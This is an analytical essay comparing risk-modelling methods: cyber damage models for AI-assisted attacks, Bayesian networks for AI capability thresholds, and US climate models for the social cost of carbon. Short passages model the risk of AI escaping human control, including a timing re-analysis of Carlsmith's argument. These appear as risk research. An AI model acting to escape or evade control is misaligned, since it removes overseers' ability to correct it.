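Differences in structure are harder to overcome. A model used for a threshold on total damage needs wide scope, while one used to rank measures needs fine detail about the routes those measures affect and can ignore the rest. Jackson and colleagues also expect thresholds that regulators set in advance to need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. One model could in theory meet all these needs, but it would be expensive to build and hard to run the same way twice.

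The consensus is limited evidence, because it comes from opinions given at a workshop and the paper does not report how many of the 22 experts agreed. The paper's authors are also not neutral, since six of the eleven had helped develop one of the two methods it compares for modelling AI-enabled attacks. Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and Nada Madkour worked on the threshold method, while Malcolm Murray, Jakub Kryś and Henry Papadatos worked on the damage estimates. People who designed two different methods have an obvious reason to conclude that the field needs both. They also know the difficulties at first hand, so their view deserves some weight, but examining the methods themselves is a better test of it.

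### Six steps to an estimate of damage

The method of Murray and colleagues estimates how much damage a type of attack causes in a year, and how much AI adds to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applies the method to nine types of attack. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for this type, so it is the best one to follow through the six steps.

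The modellers first chose nine scenarios from 560 combinations of actor, target and vector (the method of attack). They favoured combinations that have been common in the past, and removed those that were unrealistic, those that were nearly identical to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Four of them form two pairs, one about firms and one about infrastructure. The scenarios in each pair differ mainly in the size of the target, because the modellers wanted to know whether AI would let attackers move up to larger victims.

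In the second step, the modellers apply the basic risk equation to each scenario, splitting the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They then divide the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They include a tactic only if failure at that stage would end the attack, and they treat each stage as either a success or a failure.

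In the third step, the modellers estimate the baseline, meaning the damage if attackers had no useful help from AI. They draw on incident reports, industry surveys and case studies, and an expert reviews each model. For ransomware against smaller firms, they assume 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, at a cost to the victim of roughly $0.8 million each:

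$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

To test whether reviewers would notice errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single trial with one reviewer.

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The modellers picked two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Some parameters, such as skill at negotiating a ransom, had no close match in either benchmark, so the modellers used Cybench as a rough substitute for that one.

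In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the parameters. They imagine a particular task is the hardest an AI system can solve, and estimate each parameter for attackers who have that system. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty shows how the danger would grow as AI improves. The modellers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

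Finally, the modellers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation. This gives a distribution of yearly damage for each scenario at each level of AI ability. When a new AI system appears, analysts can enter its benchmark scores and get a new estimate without consulting the experts again.

### What the nine models found

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in email fraud by amateurs, because AI can write convincing personal messages and gather information about their recipients. Murray and colleagues also considered an AI system that could solve every task they had selected from the benchmarks, and found a further increase in damage. AI has advanced a good deal since October 2025, so this second case may now be more relevant.

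The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general, because the modellers had already left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The sizes and causes of the increases are more informative.

In the two exceptions, ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, expected damage was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the modellers attribute part of the decrease to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which excluded many very high values and lowered the average. The decrease may therefore be due more to the method than to how attackers use AI.

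No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The number of attackers, for example, mattered greatly in one scenario but could be unimportant in another, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. This suggests that a defensive measure that works well against one type of attack may do little against another.

In the paired scenarios, AI increased both the number of attackers and the number of successful attacks much more for smaller firms than for large ones. The models therefore provided no clear evidence that AI would help ransomware groups move up to larger victims. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

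All these results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. In the scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. If the same pattern holds for the other eight models, they underestimate the effect of AI.

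The simulated experts' uncertainty was also wide. For ransomware against smaller firms with the AI of October 2025, the middle 90 percent of their results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as working out which risks to tackle first.

### A network for judging thresholds

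The threshold method starts from a different problem, in the rules AI companies have published on which cyber abilities would make a system too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed these rules and found many of them vague. The rules refer to "meaningful" or "significant" help for attackers without defining either word, and often don't make clear what the help is measured against. A few include numbers. Magic, an AI company, set one of its limits at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's rules proposed a limit based on doubling an attacker's productivity, which the company later removed.

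Most of these rules also treat a system as either above or below a threshold. Jackson and colleagues propose instead using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that the threshold has been crossed. The builders divide the wording of the threshold into parts, then divide those parts into variables for which they can find evidence. The probabilities come from test results, incident data and expert judgement. The final variable might have four states: low, medium, high and intolerable.

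When new evidence arrives, the network updates every probability that depends on it. Suppose a regulator will order an audit if there is more than a 25 percent chance that an AI system is intolerably dangerous (the figures are again invented). Analysts start by giving the system a 10 percent chance. It then passes a test that 80 percent of intolerably dangerous systems would pass, but only 20 percent of other systems. The new probability is

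$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

The regulator therefore orders an audit. If the analysts had started with a probability of 5 percent, the same test result would have raised it only to about 17 percent, and the regulator would not have ordered an audit. The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the decision can still depend on a starting value based on judgement.

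Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, the use of messages meant to trick people into giving away information or access. They collect evidence on both attack and defence. In one study they cite, by Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of people clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. An AI model in the same study detected 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. A network can include both findings, so that better defences offset some of the danger from better attacks.

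Nobody has yet filled the network with numbers that could support a real decision. Jackson and colleagues describe their networks as illustrative and report no probability that any threshold has been passed. They found plenty of information about phishing, but no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities a network needs. The outcome in their main example is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is far short of serious harm to society.

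The threshold that Jackson and colleagues use as an example is also imprecise. Part of it refers to "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they concede that it keeps some of the faults they criticise in the companies' rules. They argue that dividing the threshold into measurable variables would make it precise. But the people building the network would then have to decide what counts as dramatic, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that how much risk a society should tolerate is not a statistical question.

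They are unsure whether the best design would be several networks, perhaps one for each class of threshold, or one large network for many thresholds. In the near term, they expect researchers to build small or medium-sized networks that answer fairly narrow questions. They base this on what is feasible now, and better data could change it.

### What each method does well

The damage models are best at showing where AI helps attackers and where defenders should respond. Each stage of an attack has its own probability, so an analyst can lower one to represent a safety measure and see how much the estimated damage falls. As with the blackout example, comparisons within a scenario can be useful even when the total is very uncertain.

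The same models are much less suited to judging whether risk exceeds a threshold. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for ransomware damage to smaller firms, the range of $9 million to $1.7 billion would include values above and below it. The nine models also leave out most of the 560 combinations, so they cannot give the total damage from AI-enabled attacks. Murray and colleagues say they gave up some breadth for depth, the sacrifice of generality that Levins described, because experts could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios.

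Even so, Murray and colleagues think their method can help set thresholds. They would work out how each scenario relates to the wider class of attacks it represents, then convert the general threshold into one for that scenario. Suppose the limit on damage from all AI-enabled attacks is $10 billion a year. The limit for one scenario would be $100 million if it accounts for 1 percent of the damage, or $200 million if it accounts for 2 percent. An estimate of $150 million would exceed the first limit but not the second, and the model of the scenario cannot show which percentage is right.

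The proposed network is better suited to thresholds because it gives regulators the probability they want and includes defences, which the damage models largely hold fixed. But a network that ends in categories such as "high" and "intolerable" does not give the damage in dollars, so it would be of limited use to an insurer or an official weighing costs against benefits. Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

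The comparison is uneven because only the damage models have produced results. They have been through at least one round of estimates, and their weaknesses are visible. The network might handle thresholds better, but its uncertainty might be just as wide once someone fills in its values.

The two methods also don't divide the work as neatly as the workshop paper suggests. Both use Bayesian networks, but they include different variables and report different kinds of result. Each group also claims that its method could do part of the other's job. Murray and colleagues offer theirs for setting thresholds, while Jackson and colleagues expect a finished network to show which defence reduces risk the most. If either claim proved correct, one model could answer both questions. For now, the evidence for separate models is that the only method with results is much better at answering one question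 than the other.

### When separate answers conflict

Supporters of an integrated model can best reply that these questions overlap. Modellers need to estimate how capable attackers are and how well defences work, both to judge whether a threshold has been passed and to find which measure would help most. Separate teams may make different assumptions about these and give a government contradictory answers.

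The two cyber methods could easily produce such a conflict. The damage models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, and do not cover defenders' responses in detail. The threshold network would include the defences. If AI greatly strengthened both attackers and defenders, the damage models might show a steep rise in losses while the network showed that no threshold had been passed, which could understandably confuse a minister who received both results.

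Yet these two results would be compatible, because one would describe the damage if defences stayed as they are and the other would describe the danger after defences had improved. The minister would need to know these assumptions, but that does not require a single model. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for them and the level of confidence. The record was meant to show when a model needs updating, but teams that shared it could also use it to find out why their results differ.

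A more serious conflict arises when two models give different values for the same quantity under the same conditions. One of the nine cyber scenarios shows how this could happen. In it, criminals steal login details and sell them to others, some of whom use them for ransomware attacks. Murray and colleagues made only a rough estimate of the cost of those later attacks, although their ransomware models treat similar costs in much more detail. They suggest that connecting the models could solve this problem. An integrated model would avoid it by using a single value throughout.

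A single value is consistent but may still be wrong. The human and simulated experts disagreed by up to a factor of ten about AI's effect on the same scenario, even though they used the same model structure. An integrated model would have to choose between such estimates or blend them, and people who saw only the final result might never learn of the disagreement. Separate models at least make it easier to notice.

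The reply is strongest for decisions that need both answers at once. Suppose the network gives a 40 percent probability that a threshold has been passed, and the damage models show that a safety measure would reduce losses by 30 percent. A regulator who wants the probability below 25 percent cannot work out from these results, even together, whether the measure is enough, because a 30 percent fall in losses has no fixed effect on the probability.

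This kind of decision is common. Regulators who find a risk too high will usually ask what would make it acceptable, and Murray and colleagues include that question in their procedure for thresholds. Answering it requires the two models to share at least one variable, such as the probability that an attack succeeds. Analysts could then use the damage model to calculate how the measure changes that probability, and enter the new value in the network. They would need to give the shared variable the same meaning and value in both models, but they could leave the rest of the two models separate.

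## The case for linked modules and model ensembles

Supporters of the compromise want to keep separate models but connect them, either through shared modules or by comparing their results in an ensemble. US officials have long used both approaches in climate policy, because they have had to put a price on the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

### What a climate model joins together

That price is the social cost of carbon, meaning the value today of all the future harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies use it to value rules that cut emissions. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) describes how US agencies chose a value before they had an official figure. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards called the value too uncertain to include, which in effect made it zero. A federal court rejected this in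 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then averaged estimates of $14 and zero to get $7, and a few months later recommended $33 for worldwide damage. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the same survey of published estimates and got $40 or $68. The fuel economy agency had averaged all 125 estimates, while the EPA used only the newer ones and grouped them by discount rate.

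The published estimates come mostly from integrated assessment models, which combine climate science and economics. *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus, 2011) traces these models back to the 1970s. The best known is William Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy). In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, which raise the concentration of greenhouse gases and warm the planet, and the warming reduces economic output. To find the social cost of carbon, modellers run such a model with and without an extra pulse of emissions, then convert the difference in damage for each future year to today's money.

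Two of these steps account for much of the controversy. One turns warming into economic loss. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, gives the formula from a 2008 version of DICE:

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi_1 T + \pi_2 T^2}$$

L is the share of output that remains after T degrees Celsius of warming. The modeller chooses π₁ and π₂. For example, if π₁ is zero and π₂ is 0.0025, the economy keeps 99 percent of its output at 2 degrees and 96 percent at 4 degrees.

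The other step is discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones. The usual formula for the discount rate is

$$R = \delta + \eta g$$

Here δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With growth of 2 percent a year, Nordhaus's choices (δ = 1.5 percent, η = 2) give a discount rate of 5.5 percent, while the economist Nicholas Stern's choices in a 2007 review (δ close to zero, η = 1) give about 2 percent. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $4,700 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $138,000 at Stern's.

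### Pindyck's criticism and the replies

Pindyck called integrated assessment models of climate change "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", partly because modellers can get almost any answer by choosing their inputs. Nordhaus's work implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 a ton or less, and Stern's implied more than $200. Either would have reached the other's conclusion by using the other's assumptions.

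A second reason was that modellers had made up the damage formulas. No economic theory gives the shape of L, so they picked values that matched common opinion about 2 to 4 degrees of warming, then applied the formula to 5 degrees or more. Suppose two curves both give a 1 percent loss at 2 degrees, but one grows with the square of the warming and the other with its fourth power. At 6 degrees, the first gives a loss of 9 percent and the second 81 percent. Observations of mild warming would have to be very precise to show which curve is right.

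The amount of warming is uncertain as well. The planet's response to a doubling of greenhouse gases depends on feedbacks, such as changes in cloud cover, that strengthen the initial warming:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0}{1 - f}$$

λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is their combined strength. If λ₀ is 1.2 degrees, then f = 0.6 gives 3 degrees of warming and f = 0.8 gives 6. A modest error in f therefore becomes a large error in temperature, and the damage formula enlarges it again.

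Pindyck's most serious criticism was that the models provide no information about the possibility of a catastrophe, which matters most to the social cost of carbon. Pindyck preferred to start with a few plausible catastrophes, give each a rough probability and size, and calculate what it would be worth to avoid them. Analysts took this approach to nuclear war during the Cold War. In effect, Pindyck wanted to replace an integrated model with a purpose-specific one. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* points out that people who cite this criticism often ignore Pindyck's conclusion that governments should not wait to act.

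Defenders of the models replied that the uncertainty would remain without them. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, distinguishes the highly aggregated models used for carbon prices from more detailed ones that need not reduce every impact to a single figure. According to Metcalf and Stock, Weyant blames the wide range of estimates more on gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than on flaws in the models. Metcalf and Stock add that a government without an estimate effectively uses zero, which is certainly wrong. They want officials to treat the estimate as the latest result of a process that keeps improving.

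*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) discusses another defence, that modellers can assign probability distributions to the parameters they don't know. This helps if the value of π₂ is uncertain. But no distribution for π₂ will turn a curve that grows with the square of the temperature into one that grows with its fourth power. A modeller has to think of the fourth-power curve and include it.

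The replies make a good case for having an official estimate, but they don't answer the criticism about catastrophes. Metcalf and Stock leave open whether to calculate that part of the cost separately. Pindyck's alternative has a similar weakness, since someone must still supply the "plausible" probabilities, but it has the advantage of making clear that they are guesses.

### From three whole models to four modules

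When Pindyck wrote, the official US estimate already came from an ensemble. An Interagency Working Group had run three integrated models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, with five sets of economic assumptions and 10,000 random draws of the climate's sensitivity. This produced 150,000 results for each discount rate, and the group weighted the models equally. Metcalf and Stock report the group's 2016 figures for a ton emitted in 2020: $12 at a discount rate of 5 percent, $42 at 3 percent and $62 at 2.5 percent. FUND consistently gave lower damage than the other models, but the group did not explain why and made little use of the disagreement among the models.

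In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended splitting the calculation of the social cost of carbon into four modules. The first would project population, income and emissions. The second would turn emissions into temperature and sea level, the third would turn these into yearly damage, and the fourth would discount the damage to a present value. The Academies argued that, for at least some steps, a single common module could be more transparent than an average of several models, and closer to the science. They found that none of the three models then in use had a climate component that fully met their standards. A simple climate model called FaIR did, so the government could use it for the climate module and leave the economic modules to economists.

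EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) put this advice into practice.

| Module | What it produces | What the EPA used |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomics and emissions | Population, income and emissions | Projections with probabilities from Resources for the Future, a research institute |
| Climate | Gas concentrations and temperature | FaIR |
| Damages | Yearly harm in dollars | Three alternatives: DSCIM, GIVE and a formula by Howard and Sterner |
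| Discounting | Value in today's money | Rates that start near 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 percent |

DSCIM estimates damage sector by sector for areas smaller than a country, GIVE does so country by country, and Howard and Sterner's formula summarises earlier studies. The EPA combined these three damage modules with three discount rates to get nine distributions for each gas and year, then averaged across the damage modules. The result is a chain of modules in which the third step, damage estimation, uses a small ensemble.

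The EPA also ran a Monte Carlo simulation through the whole chain, which is better than passing a single average from each module to the next. Suppose warming is equally likely to be 2 or 4 degrees, and damage is the square of the temperature. The average warming of 3 degrees gives damage of 9, but the average damage is 10, halfway between 4 and 16. Running the whole chain also accounts for common causes. Faster economic growth can increase emissions, put more property at risk and raise the discount rate, so all the later modules in a run need to use the same growth figure.

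E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* gives the earlier interim social cost of carbon as $51 a ton. *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) puts the final central estimate at $190 for 2020, about 273 percent higher. Better science explains only part of the increase, because the central discount rate also fell from 3 to 2 percent. In the 2016 figures, lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent raised the estimate by almost half.

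### What the modules solved

The new design made the estimate easier to revise. The EPA could adopt FaIR without rebuilding the economic projections, and it can replace FaIR when climate scientists produce something better. Specialists can review the part they understand. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* concludes that the EPA followed all of the Academies' near-term advice, though the institute is not neutral, since it helped build GIVE and supplied the projections. Opponents can also target individual parts. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, names the three damage models and advises lawmakers not to use them in regulation.

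Dividing the model into modules improved the individual steps more than the links between them. The National Academies called the neglect of feedbacks the main disadvantage of their own proposal. In DICE, damage reduces output within the model. In a chain of modules, the economic projections are made before the damage is calculated, so a badly damaged economy keeps growing and emitting as projected unless modelers feed the damage back into the projections. This omission could matter a great deal if warming slows growth, as Pindyck thinks likely, instead of just lowering the level of output. A one-off loss of 2 percent of output remains 2 percent, but cutting annual growth from 2 percent to 1.9 percent leaves the economy about 9 percent smaller after a century.

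A module also cannot supply damages that nobody has estimated. The EPA acknowledges that its calculation implicitly counts them as zero, and that its figures are therefore probably too low. The dispute over discounting also remained unresolved, which is why the EPA reported three rates. Metcalf and Stock had expected this because the disagreement is partly philosophical. Expert review can improve an estimate of interest rates, but it cannot settle how much the welfare of people born in 2150 should count.

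The design also needs an institution to maintain it. The Academies recommended an update roughly every five years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* reports that President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017, shortly after the Academies published their advice. The Biden administration revived the group in 2021, and the EPA published its own estimate to support a rule on oil and gas industry emissions.

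Since then the second Trump administration has been removing the kind of rules the estimate was meant to inform. *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant Rules* (Gross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EPA revoked limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, arguing that these emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution. *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026) reports that the next month the administration announced it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. The EPA has little use for a more accurate damage module if it rejects the premise that emissions do harm.

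### Averaging several models

The EPA simply averaged its damage modules. Bayesian model averaging is a more ambitious method, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{catastrophe} \mid M_k)$$

Each model M_k gives a probability of catastrophe, and its weight w_k is the probability that the model is right, given the data. The weights add up to 1. If one model gives 1 percent and has a weight of 0.6, and another gives 5 percent and has a weight of 0.4, the combined probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 percent.

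The average can hide what a decision maker most needs to know. If a regulator will not accept a risk above 3 percent, an average of 2.6 percent is within the limit, but there is a 40 percent chance that the model giving 5 percent is the right one. The regulator should see both models' results as well as the average. Jackson and colleagues, who favour ensembles for AI risk, consider disagreement between models useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

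The weights come from a second formula:

$$w_k \propto P(M_k) \times P(\text{data} \mid M_k)$$

The analyst gives each model a starting weight based on judgement, then multiplies it by the probability the model gave to what happened. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where the method has worked well. Forecasters can compare their models with the weather every day, so a poor model soon loses weight.

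Catastrophes are too rare to provide this feedback. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 while the other puts it at 5 in 10,000. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the weights would move from 50–50 to about 50.5–49.5 in favor of the first model. Reaching 60–40 would take roughly a thousand such years. In practice, the weights for rare catastrophes are the analyst's opinion, and the formula can make them look better founded than they are.

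Analysts can avoid weights altogether by using *robust decision making*, which means looking for a policy that does tolerably well under every model instead of the best policy under their average. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of how climate models handle uncertainty, covers this approach. It suits cases where nobody can defend the weights, but it gives a great deal of influence to the most extreme model.

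### How structure alone can change a result

An average across models includes only those that someone has built. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which variables belong in a model and how they connect. Analysts tend to give it less attention than doubt about the numbers.

One analyst tested the importance of timing on Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI, which does not model when each step happens. The analyst kept a similar chain of steps but required the AI catastrophe to happen before any other catastrophe and before researchers completely solved the problem of controlling AI. The probabilities and dates came from a survey of people interested in AI risk. The median answers put the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and the solution in 2060, so a model that used only medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first.

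The analyst held the probability of each step fixed, drew the dates from the survey answers, and simulated thousands of times which event would come first. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from AI out of human control fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, because something else happened first in nearly a third of the cases that would have ended in an AI catastrophe.

The lower figure is not necessarily the better one. Some of the 3.1-point drop went to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so the estimated total risk fell by less than that. The new model also assumes that researchers solve the whole control problem at a single moment, which Carlsmith's does not need to assume. The analyst did not consider the new structure better for every purpose. The exercise shows that analysts could have spent years refining Carlsmith's six probabilities without finding an effect of this size, because the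 effect came from something those probabilities do not describe.

### Agreement about order

Models that give different estimates of the total risk may still support the same action. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. In the invented example below, two models of the same cyber attacks differ tenfold in their estimates of total damage.

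| Measure | Yearly saving in model A (total damage $100 million) | Yearly saving in model B (total damage $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Install software fixes faster | $40 million | $350 million |
| Keep backups offline | $25 million | $300 million |
| Train staff | $10 million | $120 million |

If the measures cost the same and an agency can afford only one, it should choose faster fixes whichever model is right, so it does not need to settle the dispute about the total. Agreement on the ranking is often a more realistic goal than agreement on amounts, because errors in shared factors leave the ranking unchanged, as in the blackout example.

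The ranking does not show whether the best measure is worth buying. If faster fixes cost $60 million a year, they save less than they cost in model A and almost six times their cost in model B. The ranking also does not show whether the risk exceeds a limit that falls between the two totals, such as $500 million. Ensembles are therefore most useful to an official who has already decided to spend a fixed sum.

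### When models agree for bad reasons

Agreement among models is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Pindyck gives an example of models failing this test. Nordhaus supported the damage figures in DICE by citing a 2007 report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate research for governments. The report put losses at 1 to 5 percent of output for 4 degrees of warming. Pindyck called this "a bit circular" because the IPCC had taken those figures from a survey of several integrated assessment models.

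A small calculation shows how much shared assumptions can matter. Suppose three models each compare two safety measures, and each has a 20 percent chance of ranking the wrong one higher. If their errors are independent, all three will agree 52 percent of the time, and when they agree, they will be wrong only about 1.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose that all three models share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that they all choose wrongly if it is. Each model is still wrong 20 percent of the time overall, so the shared assumption accounts for half of its chance of error. The rest of the models' errors are independent. The models now agree more often, 73 percent of the time, but when they agree there is a 14 percent chance that they are wrong. An official who did not know about the shared assumption would trust the models' agreement more because it was more frequent,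 even though it was less reliable.

The EPA's damage modules fall between these cases. Resources for the Future describes them as largely independent lines of evidence, and they do use different methods. But all three receive the same economic projections and the same temperatures, so their agreement is not evidence that those inputs are right. Two of them also have a similar bias, which averaging does not remove. In its response to peer reviewers, EPA (2023) explains that GIVE and DSCIM both make optimistic assumptions about how well coasts will adapt, and so probably underestimate coastal damage.

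The two forms of the compromise therefore conflict. A shared module prevents contradictions of the kind the US agencies produced in 2008, but it removes a chance to discover that the module is wrong. Sharing makes sense where the science is strong and competing versions would add little except confusion. Where knowledge is weak, as it is for climate damage, several independent versions are worth the extra work. The EPA broadly followed this pattern by using one climate module and three damage modules.

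Teams modelling AI risk could easily lose their independence from one another without noticing. Jackson and colleagues warn that language models' estimates reflect their training data. If two teams build different risk models but get their numbers by asking similar AI systems to act as experts, their results may match because the systems learned from the same texts. The teams could check for this by tracing each important number to its source, replacing any they share, and seeing whether the models still agree.

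### Shared parts for AI risk models

MTAIR divided its map of the AI debate into modules, but they all belonged to one project. Separate teams that want to exchange modules first need a common list of the steps an attacker or an AI system might take. MITRE ATT&CK provides such a list for cybersecurity, and the cyber damage models use it. Jackson and colleagues call it a good starting point, and report that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, or for loss of control.

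Modules have to agree on exactly what each number means, as well as what it is called. Suppose one team supplies a 10 percent probability that an attacker breaks into a network on a single attempt, but another team's model needs the probability of a break-in during a month. If attackers make seven independent attempts a month, that probability is about 52 percent. Entering 10 percent would understate the danger by a factor of five, and the software would not reveal the mistake. The teams would also have to record what defences the figure assumes and which AI systems the attacker can use.

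Loss of control is harder to standardise than cyber attacks. ATT&CK is based on observed attacks, but there are few documented cases of AI systems escaping human control from which to learn the usual stages. Researchers also disagree about the concepts, as the MTAIR team found. An early standard could be harmful if it led every team to leave out the same route to disaster.

Someone would also have to keep the shared parts up to date as attackers, defences and AI systems change. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants considered risk modelling under-resourced and expected it to struggle to keep pace. In cybersecurity, a funded group could start with a few modules that several models already need, such as the number of attackers and their chance of getting into a network. For loss of control, it makes more sense for now to let teams build different models and compare them.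 Comparing them will still require some translation between models, because two that divide the problem differently may share no variable except the final catastrophe.

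## How much detail the evidence can support

The more detailed a model is, the more numbers someone has to supply, whether analysts build one model, several models or a set of modules. The burden depends on how many parameters a model has and how they connect. Critics usually raise this burden as an objection to integrated models, but a model of one kind of cyber attack can easily have more parameters than a coarse model of every global risk.

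### How the numbers multiply

A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parameters, any of which may be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45. A hundred make 4,950. If two parameters are correlated, an error in one estimate is a reason to expect an error in the other. For example, an AI system that is better than expected at writing malware is probably also better than expected at hiding it. Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

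Modellers can include the correlations, but this usually takes more numbers. One tool is a copula, a formula that sets how strongly several uncertain quantities move together without changing the range of each. SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber damage models, decided against copulas. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its public summary of the work, the team explains that experts would also have had to estimate the copulas' parameters, and that the harm from poor estimates might outweigh the benefit. Murray and colleagues use a simpler, partial remedy. Each run of their Monte Carlo simulation takes all its values from a single expert, so an expert who gives high figures for one step also supplies the figures for the others.

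Dividing a hundred parameters equally among ten models would put only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of parameters in the same model. The correlations between the other 4,500 pairs would still exist, but no model would include them.

Probability tables grow even faster. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents (the variables whose arrows point to it) needs 2 to the power k probabilities, so ten parents require 1,024. Variables with more states need more still. If three parents have five states each, an expert must answer the same question 125 times, once for each combination of states. According to *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, it is almost impossible to keep answers consistent when the expert gives them far apart.

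Some models avoid this growth. If an attack has ten steps and fails when any step fails, the analyst needs only ten probabilities, one for the success of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Large tables arise when several causes can combine to produce the same effect.

### A rule in place of a table

The usual shortcut is a rule called noisy-OR. Each cause that is present has its own probability, p, of producing the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails to produce it:

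$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 probability of getting into a network by phishing and a 0.4 probability of getting in through a software flaw. If the attacker can try both, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. With this rule, a model with ten causes needs only ten probabilities, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of causes.

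The rule assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone, and that no cause makes another more or less effective. It also needs a base rate, p₀, if causes outside the model could produce the effect. When the expert's figure for each cause already includes that background chance, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - p_0) \prod_{i \text{ present}} \frac{1 - p_i}{1 - p_0}$$

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) compared the rule with a plant pathologist's estimates in a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn could each make a tree grow late in the season. The pathologist had estimated all eight combinations, but the rule needed only four numbers. The estimated chance of late growth was 0.1 with none of these causes, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone and 0.8 after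 late pruning alone. For a warm autumn and late pruning together, the rule gave 0.91 and the pathologist had said 0.9. For another variable, ten numbers gave results very similar to the pathologist's full set of 54. The rule can therefore reproduce an expert's opinion from fewer estimates, but that opinion may still be wrong.

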